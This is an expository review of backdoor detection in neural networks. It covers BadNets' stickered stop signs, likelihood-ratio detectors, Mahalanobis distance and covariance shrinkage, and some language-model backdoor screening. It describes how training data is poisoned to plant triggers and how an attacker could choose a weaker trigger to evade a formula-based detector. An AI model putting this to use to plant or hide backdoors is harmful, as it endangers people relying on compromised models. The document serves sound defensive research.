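# Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks When the Clean and Backdoor Distributions Are Unknown

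## What a backdoor is and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor, which some authors call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves normally. Most research on backdoors concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Whoever plants the backdoor usually picks one of these classes, called the target class, as the output for inputs that contain the trigger.

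The first such attacks on deep networks appeared in 2017, and the first defences a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences alone. Much of that work addresses the statistical question of whether an item looks like ordinary data or like data with a trigger in it. An ideal detector would use the exact distributions of both kinds of data, but a real defender knows neither, so the available options depend on what the defender has access to.

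### A stop sign with a sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the field's standard example of a backdoor. The researchers played a dishonest contractor hired to train a detector for US road signs. The training set had 8,612 images in three classes (stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs). They made copies of stop-sign images with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, labelled the copies "speed limit", and trained the network on the genuine and doctored images together. Because training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels, the network learned to read road signs and also to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

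Gu and his co-authors tried three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean pictures, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. A customer who tests the product on held-out pictures will probably accept it, since none of those pictures has a sticker. The network backdoored with the bomb sticker recognised only 76.3% of genuine speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained one. A customer who broke the results down by class might have wondered why, but could not have inferred from the drop that a sticker was involved.

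A dishonest contractor is only one possible source of a backdoor. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) distinguishes a data-collection scenario, in which the attacker changes only the training data, from a supply-chain scenario, in which the attacker may control the whole training process and pass on a finished model. Retraining such a model on clean data does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues used only clean Swedish pictures to adapt a backdoored US network to Swedish road signs, the adapted network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

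Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make an ordinary network misclassify them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which describes an early detection system, distinguishes the two by noting that an adversarial change works only on the image it was crafted for and needs no tampering with the model, whereas a backdoor trigger works on many images because someone altered the model beforehand. The distinction is not always this clear, because researchers had by then also found single changes that fool an untampered network on many images.

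### Clean and triggered inputs as clouds of points

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the road-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Many detectors look for traces like this in the activations of a chosen layer, which they treat as a list of d numbers called the representation of the input. For the last hidden layer of the road-sign network, d is 4,096.

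The geometry is easier to see with d = 2, where each picture becomes a point in the plane. Clean stop signs form a cloud around some centre. Suppose the two activations tend to rise and fall together, perhaps because both respond to bright light. The cloud is then a narrow, tilted ellipse. The covariance matrix Σ describes this shape. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two activations, and its off-diagonal entries are their covariance, which measures how far they move together. If both variances are 5 and the covariance is 4, the ellipse is tilted at 45 degrees, and the cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along the ellipse and 1 across it.

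Suppose the sticker moves every point by the same shift t, of length 3. If the shift runs along the ellipse's long axis, it amounts to one standard deviation, and the clean and triggered clouds largely overlap. If it runs along the short axis, it amounts to three, and they barely overlap. Detection is easier in the second case, but seeing this requires the covariance, because each activation on its own moves by about 2.1 in both cases, slightly less than its standard deviation of 2.2.

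Real representations can look like the hard case, with clean and poisoned points overlapping. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows this overlap in a two-dimensional projection of the representations of a poisoned class of photographs. Such a projection can hide a gap in another direction, so it doesn't establish whether a detector could separate the points.

A detector gives each item a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Its true positive rate, or power, is the share of backdoored items that it flags. Its false positive rate, α, is the share of clean items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The usual aim, as Xian, Wang and colleagues state it in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, is to fix the largest tolerable α in advance and then catch as many backdoored items as possible. In the two-dimensional example,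 suppose the clouds are bell-shaped and the score measures position along the direction of the shift. With α at 5%, the detector catches about 91% of triggered signs when the shift runs across the ellipse and about 26% when it runs along it. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the probability that a random backdoored item scores higher than a random clean one. It is 0.98 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

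These rates do not reflect how rare the backdoored items are. Abad and colleagues found that researchers most often poison 1% or 5% of the training data. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the detector PSBD caught every poisoned image in a set that was 1% poisoned, with a false positive rate of 11.3%. At that rate, it discarded about eleven clean images for each poisoned one.

The example above also used the direction of the shift, which a defender doesn't know. If P0 is the distribution of clean inputs and Pb is the distribution of triggered inputs, the best possible score is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under Pb divided by its probability under P0. Computing it exactly requires both distributions.

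Because Pb is unknown, the defender does not know what form the trigger takes. It could be a sticker, but *FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also lists photographic filters that change every pixel and natural features such as the meadow behind a sheep. The defender does not know the target class either, or whether the trigger works on every class or only on some, as in the stop-sign attack. The poisoned fraction ε is unknown too, so the defender cannot tell how much of the data to suspect. There may also have been no attack, in which case a procedure that always discards the most suspicious 1% of a dataset will discard good data.

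### Three detection tasks

What counts as a false positive depends on what the defender is inspecting. In one task, the defender inspects training examples. They have the whole dataset, including its labels, and normally train a network on it to obtain representations. In the road-sign case, they must find the stickered stop signs labeled "speed limit" before anyone ships a product. A false positive is a clean image that the defender discards. Losing this training data does the most harm if the discarded images are mostly from one class. The natural way to check for false positives is to run the detector on an unpoisoned dataset. Yang and colleagues did this with their own method on three image datasets, and it removed nothing.

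Another task for the defender is to decide whether a finished model is backdoored, given its weights and sometimes a few test images. Wang and colleagues searched for a small change to the input that would make the model assign every image to the same class. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes methods that look for anomalies in a model's weights without examining its input-output behaviour. A false positive in this task is a clean model judged to be backdoored, so estimating the false positive rate requires a collection of clean models.

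Researchers have often skipped that estimate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, observed that almost all defences report results on backdoored models only, although most models in circulation are presumably clean. In a later and larger survey, Abad and colleagues found that most of the papers do not discuss what the defence does to a clean model.

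The remaining task is to decide, while the model is in use, whether each new input, such as a frame from the car's camera, carries a trigger. The defender sees the input and the model's response to it. In the setting of Xian and colleagues, that response is the representation, and the defender can neither change the model nor see its training data. They point out that this differs from cleaning a training set, where the defender has both clean and triggered examples, even if they are unlabeled. When the model is in use, the first triggered sign may be the only one. Each false alarm also means that the system refuses an ordinary input. At a false positive rate of 1%, a camera that reads 10,000 clean signs raises about 100 false alarms. Fu and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that such a defender has already put an unchecked model into use.

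A sticker on a sign is a trigger only if the model has a backdoor that the sticker activates. Pichler and colleagues exclude the combination of a clean model and a triggered input from their definition of the task because they consider it unrealistic.

### What different defenders hold

The three tasks are defined by what the defender inspects. Within each task, the defender's other resources can vary, and the most important difference is whether the defender has any clean reference data, meaning samples the defender trusts to come from P0.

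Someone who runs a website for sharing models may have no clean data. Fu and colleagues designed their detector for this case, because uploaded models often come without test data, and substitute data are hard to gather for tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease. A company that trains on a third-party dataset can be in a similar position. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a defender who controls the training but has no samples beyond the suspect dataset and does not know whether it is poisoned. It aims to train a safe model despite any poison, rather than to flag the poisoned examples. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) assumes the trainer also has a small clean set, perhaps ten images per class.

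| The defender holds | Typical situation | Trusted clean samples | Works that assume it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model only | A platform that hosts other people's models | None | Fu and colleagues |
| The model and a few clean samples | A customer who buys or downloads a model | From a handful to about 1,000 | Wang and colleagues; Xian and colleagues |
| The poisoned training set only | A company that trains on third-party data | None, though most of the set is clean | *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* |
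| The poisoned set and clean samples | The same company after checking some images by hand | Typically 10 to 30 per class | *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*; Yang and colleagues |

Only the defenders in the first and third rows have no reference data, and their situations are very different. With 1% or 5% poisoning, the company in the third row has many samples from P0 but cannot tell which ones they are. The platform in the first row has no samples and must rely on the weights alone.

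Descriptions of detectors often blur these differences. Yang and colleagues correctly write that their method needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate, but it does use 30 clean images per class. That is 300 images for ten classes and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, one of their test datasets. Xian and colleagues say that neither the clean nor the backdoor distribution is known in real-world conditions, yet their defender has 1,000 clean samples by default. The defender has samples from P0 but no formula for it, so a reader who takes "unknown distribution" to mean "no clean data" will greatly overestimate what the method can do.

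The same is true of newer work on language models. *SpecGuard* (2026) inspects requests to a chatbot service in which a small draft model proposes the next pieces of text and the large model accepts or rejects them. The defender does not have access to the trigger, poisoned examples or training data. But the method needs a small amount of benign traffic to calibrate its baseline and, in its main setting, a draft model without the backdoor.

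Abad and colleagues assume that every defender has clean samples, and call this "a standard assumption in the literature". Their survey also says that access to clean training data is unrealistic for models that spread through large public repositories, and recommends using fresh samples from the same distribution instead. Older methods for judging a finished model also depend on clean data. According to Fu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse reconstructs candidate triggers on clean images, the detector ABS looks for neurons that behave oddly on clean images, and another detector, MNTD, trains a set of clean and backdoored practice models on clean labelled data.

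Detectors that use no clean samples have so far caught fewer poisoned images, though how many fewer is uncertain. Of the nine training-set detectors that Yang and colleagues compared, only FLARE and SPECTRE needed no clean samples. On average, FLARE caught between 33% and 53% of the poisoned images, depending on the dataset, and SPECTRE caught between 66% and 86%, while Yang and colleagues' own method caught more than 99%. The comparison may favor their method because they ran it themselves. But they also helped SPECTRE by giving it the target class and the number of poisoned images in advance, which no defender in the table has.

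## The best possible detector and the two distributions it needs

No real defender has both P0 and Pb. To measure how much this hurts detection, suppose a defender had formulas for both. Finding the best detector would then be a purely mathematical problem, which statisticians solved long before anyone trained a deep network.

### Ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio

In 1933, Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved the result that now carries their names. The Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to a choice between two fully specified distributions, here P0 and Pb. Fix a false positive rate α. Of all the detectors that stay within α, none has higher power than the one that flags an input z whenever

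Pb(z) / P0(z) > k,

where k is the number that exactly a share α of clean inputs exceed.

Flagging a kind of input raises the false-alarm rate by that kind's probability under P0 and the detection rate by its probability under Pb. Because the false-alarm rate can't exceed α, the defender should first flag the kinds with the highest ratio of Pb to P0, which is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a camera photographs three kinds of sign. Snow hides 4% of clean signs and 4% of triggered ones. A bright patch appears on 5% of clean signs, because of glare or graffiti, and on 76% of triggered ones. The rest look ordinary. The ratios of triggered to clean frequency are 1 for snow, 15.2 for bright patches and 0.22 for ordinary signs. With the false-alarm rate α limited to 5%, the defender flags every sign with a bright patch and catches 76% of the triggered signs. A defender who has only the clean distribution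 P0 might start by flagging whatever is rarest among clean signs, which is snow. Flagging every snowy sign uses four of the five percentage points of allowed false alarms. The remaining point is enough to flag a fifth of the signs with bright patches, so the detector catches about 19% of the triggered signs.

The general proof compares the ratio detector with any other detector that has the same false positive rate. Removing the inputs that both detectors flag leaves two sets, each flagged by only one detector, with equal probability under P0. Every input in the ratio detector's set has a ratio above k, and no input in the other set does. The ratio detector's set is therefore at least as probable under Pb, so the other detector can't detect more backdoor inputs.

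Neyman and Pearson also explained why P0 alone is not enough. They considered the old question of whether stars that look close together in the sky form a real group. They argued that a low probability of the stars being so close by chance proves nothing by itself, because the angle between two stars varies continuously and every exact value has probability zero. Similarly, every list of 512 activations is improbable under P0, so a defender needs some idea of the alternative to choose which inputs to flag.

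### The rule for two Gaussian clouds

Xian and colleagues applied the lemma to a simple version of the two clouds. Clean inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The trigger adds the same vector t to every input, so triggered inputs follow a normal distribution with mean t and the same covariance. Apart from a constant that both share, the logarithm of the clean density is −½zᵀΣ⁻¹z, and the logarithm of the triggered density is −½(z − t)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − t). Subtracting the first from the second gives

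log [Pb(z) / P0(z)] = tᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½tᵀΣ⁻¹t.

(Xian and colleagues leave out the factor ½ in their version. This squares the ratio but ranks the inputs in the same order.)

The last term is the same for every input, so the detector only has to compute tᵀΣ⁻¹z, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and compare it with a threshold. Let D² = tᵀΣ⁻¹t, so that D is the size of the shift measured in units of the clean data's own spread. The weighted sum has a standard deviation of D in both clouds. Its mean is 0 for clean inputs and D² for triggered ones. To hold the false positive rate at α, the defender sets the threshold at z_α × D, where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 5%, it is 1.645. The power is then

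Φ(D − z_α),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the two-dimensional road-sign example, D was 3 for a shift across the ellipse and 1 for a shift along it, and the formula gives the same 91% and 26%.

The rule needs both Σ and t. For example, suppose the clean activations follow the same ellipse, with variances of 5 and a covariance of 4, and the sticker raises the first activation by 3 without changing the second. The optimal score is 1.67 times the first activation minus 1.33 times the second. Subtracting the second activation helps because it varies with the first on clean signs, so the subtraction removes some of the ordinary variation. D is 2.24, and the detector catches 72% of triggered signs. A defender who knows the trigger but ignores the covariance would use only the first activation and catch 38%. Being wrong about t can be worse. If the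 shift runs along the ellipse's long axis but the score measures position along its short axis, the power is 5%, the same as flagging 5% of inputs at random.

To run the detector, the defender needs to know the direction of t but not its length. Doubling t doubles both the weighted sum and the threshold, so the detector flags the same inputs. A longer shift does make triggered inputs easier to catch.

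### Reading the trigger off a linear classifier

In this simple world, a defender with the model's weights could even work out t. Xian and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem for linear classifiers, which assign an input z to the target class when θᵀz > 0, where θ is the list of weights. The attacker may choose any shift of a fixed length c. A triggered input then has a score with mean θᵀt and variance θᵀΣθ, so the attack succeeds with probability

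Φ(θᵀt / √(θᵀΣθ)).

For a given classifier, the choice of t affects only the numerator. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, θᵀt is largest, among all shifts of length c, when t points in the same direction as θ. The best trigger is therefore

t = cθ / ‖θ‖,

and no other trigger of that length does as well. If θ is (3, 4) and c is 10, the trigger must be (6, 8). A defender who has the weights, Σ and c can write down Pb and run the optimal detector without ever having seen a triggered input.

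The theorem assumes that an attack took place. Its formula gives a "trigger" for any nonzero θ, including the weights of a classifier that was never attacked, so it can't be used to decide whether a model is backdoored. The theorem also assumes the target class is known. If the attacker could have targeted either class, the opposite shift, −cθ/‖θ‖, is also a candidate trigger.

In the linear model, an attacker can't hide a reliable trigger well from a defender who knows what it is. By the same algebra, θᵀt / √(θᵀΣθ) can't exceed D, so a trigger that works on 98% of inputs needs a D of at least 2.05. Even at that minimum, the optimal detector catches 66% of triggered inputs with α at 5%.

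### Why the theorem does not carry over to deep networks

Xian and colleagues use these assumptions to gain insight, and they say their practical detector does not rely on them. Without the assumptions, a defender can't derive Pb from the weights.

A normal distribution has a single cluster, but a dataset with ten classes is likely to form several, and the likelihood ratio is then no longer a single weighted sum. In ResNet18, the image classifier that Xian and colleagues use most, the representation consists of averages of numbers that are never negative, so it can't be exactly normal. A normal approximation might still rank inputs well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

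A deep network also has no single θ to use in the Cauchy-Schwarz argument, because its response to a small change depends on the input. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that quite different changes to an image can activate the same backdoor. In one of the paper's networks, trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs in ten classes), the planted patch succeeded on 97.3% of images and the alternatives on 99.8%. After a repair method called BAN had reduced the success rate of the original triggers to between 8% and 21%, alternatives still succeeded on 74% to 87% of images.

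This is weaker evidence against uniqueness than it looks, because the researchers fitted a separate change to each image. They leave open whether a single alternative would work on many images, and they acknowledge that a change can make the network predict the target class without using the backdoor. They also conclude, encouragingly for defenders, that detecting a backdoor may not require the exact original trigger, because any change that activates the backdoor would be enough.

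The assumption of a fixed shift fails for many common triggers even before the network processes the image. A sticker replaces the pixels underneath, so the change depends on what it covers. A blended trigger, which mixes a faint fixed picture into each image, changes dark and bright images by different amounts. If the mixture is 20% trigger, it also cuts the variance of every pixel by 36%, so triggered images have a different covariance from clean ones and the optimal rule gains a quadratic term. *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (2022) similarly criticised earlier detectors for assuming one small trigger shared by all images, although triggers vary in size, position and transparency.

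Inside the network, a fixed shift may be a tolerable approximation for some attacks. Abad and colleagues took the representations of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved them in the average direction that a patch trigger shifts representations. The mean probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. At intermediate distances, the probability varied widely between images. The test covered one attack on one network, and finding the direction required the real trigger.

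Knowing the length c is the least demanding assumption, since the optimal rule doesn't use it. How the attacker measures length matters much more. The theorem uses Euclidean length. If the attacker limits the largest change to any single coordinate, the best trigger for θ = (3, 4) has two equal entries. If the attacker may alter only one coordinate, as with a very small sticker, the best trigger leaves the first entry at zero. These triggers point in different directions, and a defender can't tell from the weights alone which limit the attacker used.

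The theorem also assumes that the attacker uses the best trigger available, which is how Xian and colleagues identify it. Real attackers can settle for less. The simple stickers that Gu and colleagues picked for their road-sign attack worked at least 90% of the time. Even a linear classifier has many near-perfect triggers. If the best trigger succeeds on 99.9% of inputs, one of the same length at 45 degrees to θ still succeeds on 98.3%. If the clean data spread equally in all directions, a defender who assumes the best trigger would catch 68% of inputs carrying this weaker one at α = 5%, compared with 91% for a defender who knows the real trigger. An attacker who expects a defender to use the formula therefore has a good reason to give up 1.6 percentage points of success.

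Xian and colleagues checked the optimal score on deep networks and found that its average differed between clean and triggered inputs across a range of attacks. But they put the real trigger into the formula instead of the one the theorem would predict. The check therefore supports the form of the score when the trigger is known, but it doesn't test whether a defender could recover the trigger from the weights. A difference in averages also doesn't show how much the two sets of scores overlap.

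### The cost of not knowing the trigger

Suppose the defender knows Σ exactly but not t. Guessing t doesn't help, because with d = 512, the width of the layer in ResNet18, a random direction is almost at right angles to the true one. For a shift with D = 4, a typical guess gives a power of about 7% if it leans toward the trigger and 3% if it leans away.

Neyman and Pearson had already studied a version of this problem and noted that there may be no single detector that is best against every alternative. They proposed judging each observation against the alternative that makes it most probable. In the Gaussian model, that alternative is t = z, and the log ratio becomes ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z. Here zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the input from the clean mean, where distance is measured in units of the data's spread. In a related example, Neyman and Pearson described the resulting rule as "essentially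 one of compromise", since it covers part of the best region for each alternative.

A test on this distance treats every direction alike, which weakens it in high dimensions. For clean inputs, the distance is a sum of 512 squared standard normal variables, so it follows a chi-square distribution with 512 degrees of freedom. Its mean is 512 and its standard deviation is √(2 × 512) = 32. A threshold of 565.7 flags about 5% of clean inputs.

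For triggered inputs, the distance follows a noncentral chi-square distribution with mean d + D² and variance 2(d + 2D²). When D = 4, the mean is 528 and the standard deviation is about 33. The threshold is then 1.14 standard deviations above the mean, so only about 13% of triggered inputs exceed it. With the same α and the same trigger, the optimal rule detects Φ(4 − 1.645), or about 99%, of them. The distance performs worse because it includes 511 directions that contribute only noise. The trigger raises its mean by 16, while its standard deviation on clean inputs is 32.

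A stronger trigger makes up for this. When D = 10, the mean is 612 and the standard deviation is 37.7, so the threshold is 1.23 standard deviations below the mean, and the test catches about 89%. To catch half of the triggered inputs, the distance test needs a D of about 7.4, while the optimal rule needs only 1.645. The gap also depends on the number of dimensions, as the power at α = 5% shows:

| Size of the shift, D | Optimal rule, any d | Distance test, d = 2 | Distance test, d = 512 | Distance test, d = 4,096 |
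|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 77% | 9% | 6% |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 13% | 7% |
| 10 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 89% | 29% |

In two dimensions, a defender loses little by not knowing the trigger, but in the 4,096 dimensions of the road-sign network's last hidden layer, the distance test barely beats random flagging unless the shift is very large.

Xian and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis distance as the optimal rule for known Gaussian distributions, and their practical detector uses a version of it with a stabilised covariance estimate. Strictly, the optimal rule is the difference between two such distances, one from the clean mean and one from the triggered mean. Their detector uses only the distance from the clean mean, and in the Gaussian model this omission accounts for the whole fall from 99% to 13%. The detector may still do well in practice, since real triggers may produce much larger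 shifts than D = 4.

Even a rough estimate of the trigger is valuable. If the data is rescaled so that every direction has the same variance, and the defender's estimate of t is then 60 degrees away from the true direction, the power at D = 4 is still 64%. This is a strong argument for trigger inversion, in which the defender searches the model for an input change that behaves like a trigger.

### What a defender must estimate or avoid

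The optimal detector leaves a defender with four unknowns: the clean mean and covariance, the trigger, the poisoned fraction and the alarm threshold.

The derivation set the clean mean to zero and took Σ as given. In practice, a defender has to estimate both. With d = 512, that means estimating 512 averages and 131,328 distinct variances and covariances. With d = 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a defender with 1,000 clean samples can't invert the ordinary estimate of Σ because there are fewer samples than dimensions.

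The trigger is harder to estimate because a defender may have no example of it, and describing it may take more than one vector. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* defines an ideal backdoor distribution by the function that adds the trigger, the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and the target label. Estimating the trigger from suspicious data can be circular. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a repair method for text models that first clusters the data to find likely poisoned examples, then infers the trigger from words or phrases that are unusually common among them. The paper notes that errors in the first step leave the estimated trigger incomplete or contaminated.

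The Neyman-Pearson rule fixes only the false positive rate and does not use the poisoned fraction ε, but a defender needs ε to judge how likely a flagged item is to be poisoned. If 1% of items are poisoned, an item is more likely poisoned than clean only when its likelihood ratio exceeds 99, and at 5% the threshold falls to 19. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which concerns the inspection of finished models, a low poisoning rate can be enough to plant a working backdoor but still leave a signal too weak to detect. Classes with unusually strong features of their own can also cause false alarms in clean models.

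In the Gaussian model, a formula gives the threshold. Elsewhere, defenders have to set it from examples they believe are clean, and those examples may not resemble what they later inspect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example from screening fine-tuned language models. The researchers set the threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models, and it flagged every backdoored model they tested. They then trained two more clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and these scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The researchers now recommend a normalised version of the score, but for one of their model families the threshold is based on a single clean model.

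## Estimating the clean side from a small trusted sample

Of the four unknowns, the clean mean and covariance are the easiest for a defender to estimate, because ordinary inputs are easy to collect. A company that buys a road-sign model, for example, can photograph some signs itself, run the photographs through the model, and estimate the mean and covariance of their representations. It can then flag any later input whose representation lies far from that mean, relative to the covariance.

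There are good reasons to expect this to work. The defender doesn't have to guess what the trigger looks like, so the same detector covers stickers, filters and triggers that nobody has published yet. The trigger also has to change the representation, because the last layer of a classifier computes its output from the representation alone. If a stickered stop sign had the same representation as a clean one, the model would classify both as stop signs. The sticker could still move the sign's representation in among those of genuine speed-limit signs, where a detector might miss it, but an attacker who only poisons training data has only indirect control over where the representation ends up.

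The sample can also be small. Xian and colleagues use 1,000 clean inputs, equal to 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report near-perfect detection with five clean images per class, or 50 for CIFAR-10. Detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, however, need a usable covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from so few samples.

### Why the sample covariance fails

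Suppose the true covariance of the clean representations is the identity matrix, so every direction has variance 1 and no two activations are correlated. The defender doesn't know this and computes the sample covariance S from n = 1,000 clean inputs with d = 512 activations each. Each entry of S is fairly accurate, with a typical error of 0.03 to 0.045, but together these errors badly distort the shape of S.

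The distortion is visible in the eigenvalues of S, which are the variances along the axes of the estimated ellipse. All 512 of them should be 1. The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the range over which they actually spread when d and n are both large:

(1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))².

With d/n = 0.512, the range is about 0.08 to 2.9. Ledoit and Wolf (2012) point out in *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* that the largest sample eigenvalues are too large on average and the smallest are too small. The smallest are too small because, with so many directions available, the 1,000 inputs are bound to vary unusually little along some of them, and some axes of S line up with those directions.

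The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of S, so errors in the small eigenvalues distort it most. A direction with an estimated variance of 0.08 gets a weight of about 12 instead of 1. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) describes inconsistencies in small eigenvalues as becoming "immense" after inversion. In this example, a fresh clean input has an average squared distance of about 1,050, roughly twice the correct value of 512.

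The inputs used in the fit look much more ordinary. Their average squared distance is about 512 whatever the data, because S was computed from them. In directions where those inputs happened to vary little, S has a small variance, so the distance gives deviations a large weight. The fitted inputs deviate only slightly in those directions, but a fresh input varies by the usual amount, so the large weight increases its distance more.

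A defender who sets the threshold on the fitted inputs might choose a squared distance of 548, which about 5% of them exceed. Fresh clean inputs average 1,050 with a standard deviation of about 95, so practically all of them would raise a false alarm. No fitted input can have a squared distance above (n − 1)²/n, or 998, but a threshold set there would still flag about 71% of fresh clean inputs.

Setting the threshold on clean inputs that weren't used in the fit restores the intended false positive rate but not the test's power. At α = 5%, the power of the distance test against a trigger with D = 10 falls from 89% with the exact covariance to about 64% with S.

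If d exceeds n, the inverse doesn't exist. After subtracting their mean, 1,000 points span at most 999 directions. In a layer with 4,096 activations, S assigns zero variance to at least 3,097 directions, so inverting it would mean dividing by zero. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, ignores the zero-variance directions, so the detector misses any trigger that moves inputs only along them. The pseudoinverse also makes the fitted distances useless. *High dimensionality* (2019) proves that once d is at least n − 1, every fitted point lies at the same distance from the centre, whatever the data. For n = 1,000, the squared distance of every point is 998.

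### How shrinkage repairs the estimate

Shrinkage mixes S with a much simpler matrix. The defender first computes the average variance, tr S/d, where tr S is the sum of the diagonal entries of S. The simple matrix has this average variance in every direction and no correlations. The defender then chooses a level ρ between 0 and 1 and uses

(1 − ρ)S + ρ(tr S/d)I,

where I is the identity matrix. The axes of the ellipse stay where they were. Each eigenvalue moves a fraction ρ of the way toward the average, so none can be zero as long as ρ is above 0. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) explains the trade-off. S is right on average but unstable when d is large, whereas a fixed simple matrix has very little estimation error but can be badly wrong about the shape.

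In the example, the average variance is about 1. With ρ = 0.5, an eigenvalue of 0.08 becomes 0.54 and an eigenvalue of 2.94 becomes 1.97. The effects on detection are large:

| | Sample covariance | Shrunk, ρ = 0.5 | True covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 0.08 to 2.94 | 0.54 to 1.97 | 1 |
| Largest weight after inversion | 12.4 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Average squared distance, fitted inputs | 512 | 448 | 512 |
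| Average squared distance, fresh clean inputs | 1,050 | 577 | 512 |
| Power for D = 10, with α held at 5% on fresh inputs | 64% | 86% | 89% |

The detector recovers most of the lost power. It also works in the 4,096-dimensional layer, where the zero eigenvalues rise to 0.5.

Even with shrinkage, the defender has to keep some clean data out of the fit and use it to set the threshold. At ρ = 0.5, fitted and fresh inputs still differ by about 130 on average, and a threshold that flags 5% of the fitted inputs would flag about 99% of fresh clean ones. *DUP* (2025) builds a detector for text models on one part of a small clean set and evaluates it on the rest. The detector combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers with another anomaly score.

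The example also makes shrinkage look better than it usually is, because the true covariance has exactly the shape that shrinkage pulls the estimate toward. Real representations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose the average variance is 1 but the variance in one direction is only 0.01. A trigger that moves inputs by one unit along that direction adds 100 to the squared distance under the true covariance, but only about 2 after shrinkage with ρ = 0.5.

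### Choosing how much to shrink

Ledoit and Wolf derived the best-known rule for choosing ρ in 2004. In the notation of *Dependency-Aware Shrinkage Priors for High Dimensional Regression* (2025), the rule uses two squared errors, which I and S would each have if they stood alone. Writing v for the expected squared error of S, and b for the squared difference between the true covariance and the equal-variance matrix, it is

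ρ = v / (v + b).

Both are sums of squared differences over all entries, divided by d. The defender can't compute them exactly, since they depend on the true covariance, but can estimate them from the sample.

When the true covariance is the identity, b is 0 and the rule gives ρ = 1, so the defender should discard S. If half of the 512 directions have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, b is 0.25. With 1,000 samples, v is about 0.51 and ρ is 0.67. With 10,000 samples, v falls to about 0.05 and ρ to 0.17, because S is more reliable.

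The rule minimises the error in the covariance matrix, but a detector uses the inverse, where the small eigenvalues matter most. The ρ that gives the best estimate of Σ may therefore not detect the most triggers. According to *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013), the method does best when the true eigenvalues are close together or d is large relative to n. With a small clean sample from a wide layer, d is large relative to n, but the true eigenvalues are often not close together.

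Experiments on a related problem suggest that the exact choice often matters little. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) used 768-dimensional representations to detect chatbot requests outside the intended categories. On one dataset, with five examples per category and 60 in total, the plain covariance gave an AUROC of 0.85. Shrinkage raised it to 0.94, both with ρ fixed at 0.1 and with the Ledoit-Wolf choice. Keeping only the variances and setting every covariance to zero did almost as well.

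Talur and colleagues also kept the same model but computed the covariance from about 30,000 examples, which raised the AUROC to 0.99. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. A covariance matrix estimated from 400 points in 768 dimensions isn't invertible, so the useful variation was probably concentrated in far fewer directions. This suggests that a modest clean sample can be enough, although an off-topic request may be easier to detect than an ordinary input with a small trigger added. Shrinkage also stopped helping when there was more data. On a dataset with 150 categories and 1,500 examples, the plain and shrunk versions both scored 0.96.

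Xian and colleagues choose ρ differently, by checking whether the inputs used for fitting and held-out inputs get similar scores. They split the clean sample into a larger and a smaller part and fit the mean and the shrunk covariance on the larger part. They compare the scores of the two parts with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the p-value is below 0.05, the two sets of scores look different and they continue searching for ρ. They repeat the procedure ten times and settle on 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and the German road-sign dataset GTSRB, 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet and 0.7 for text.

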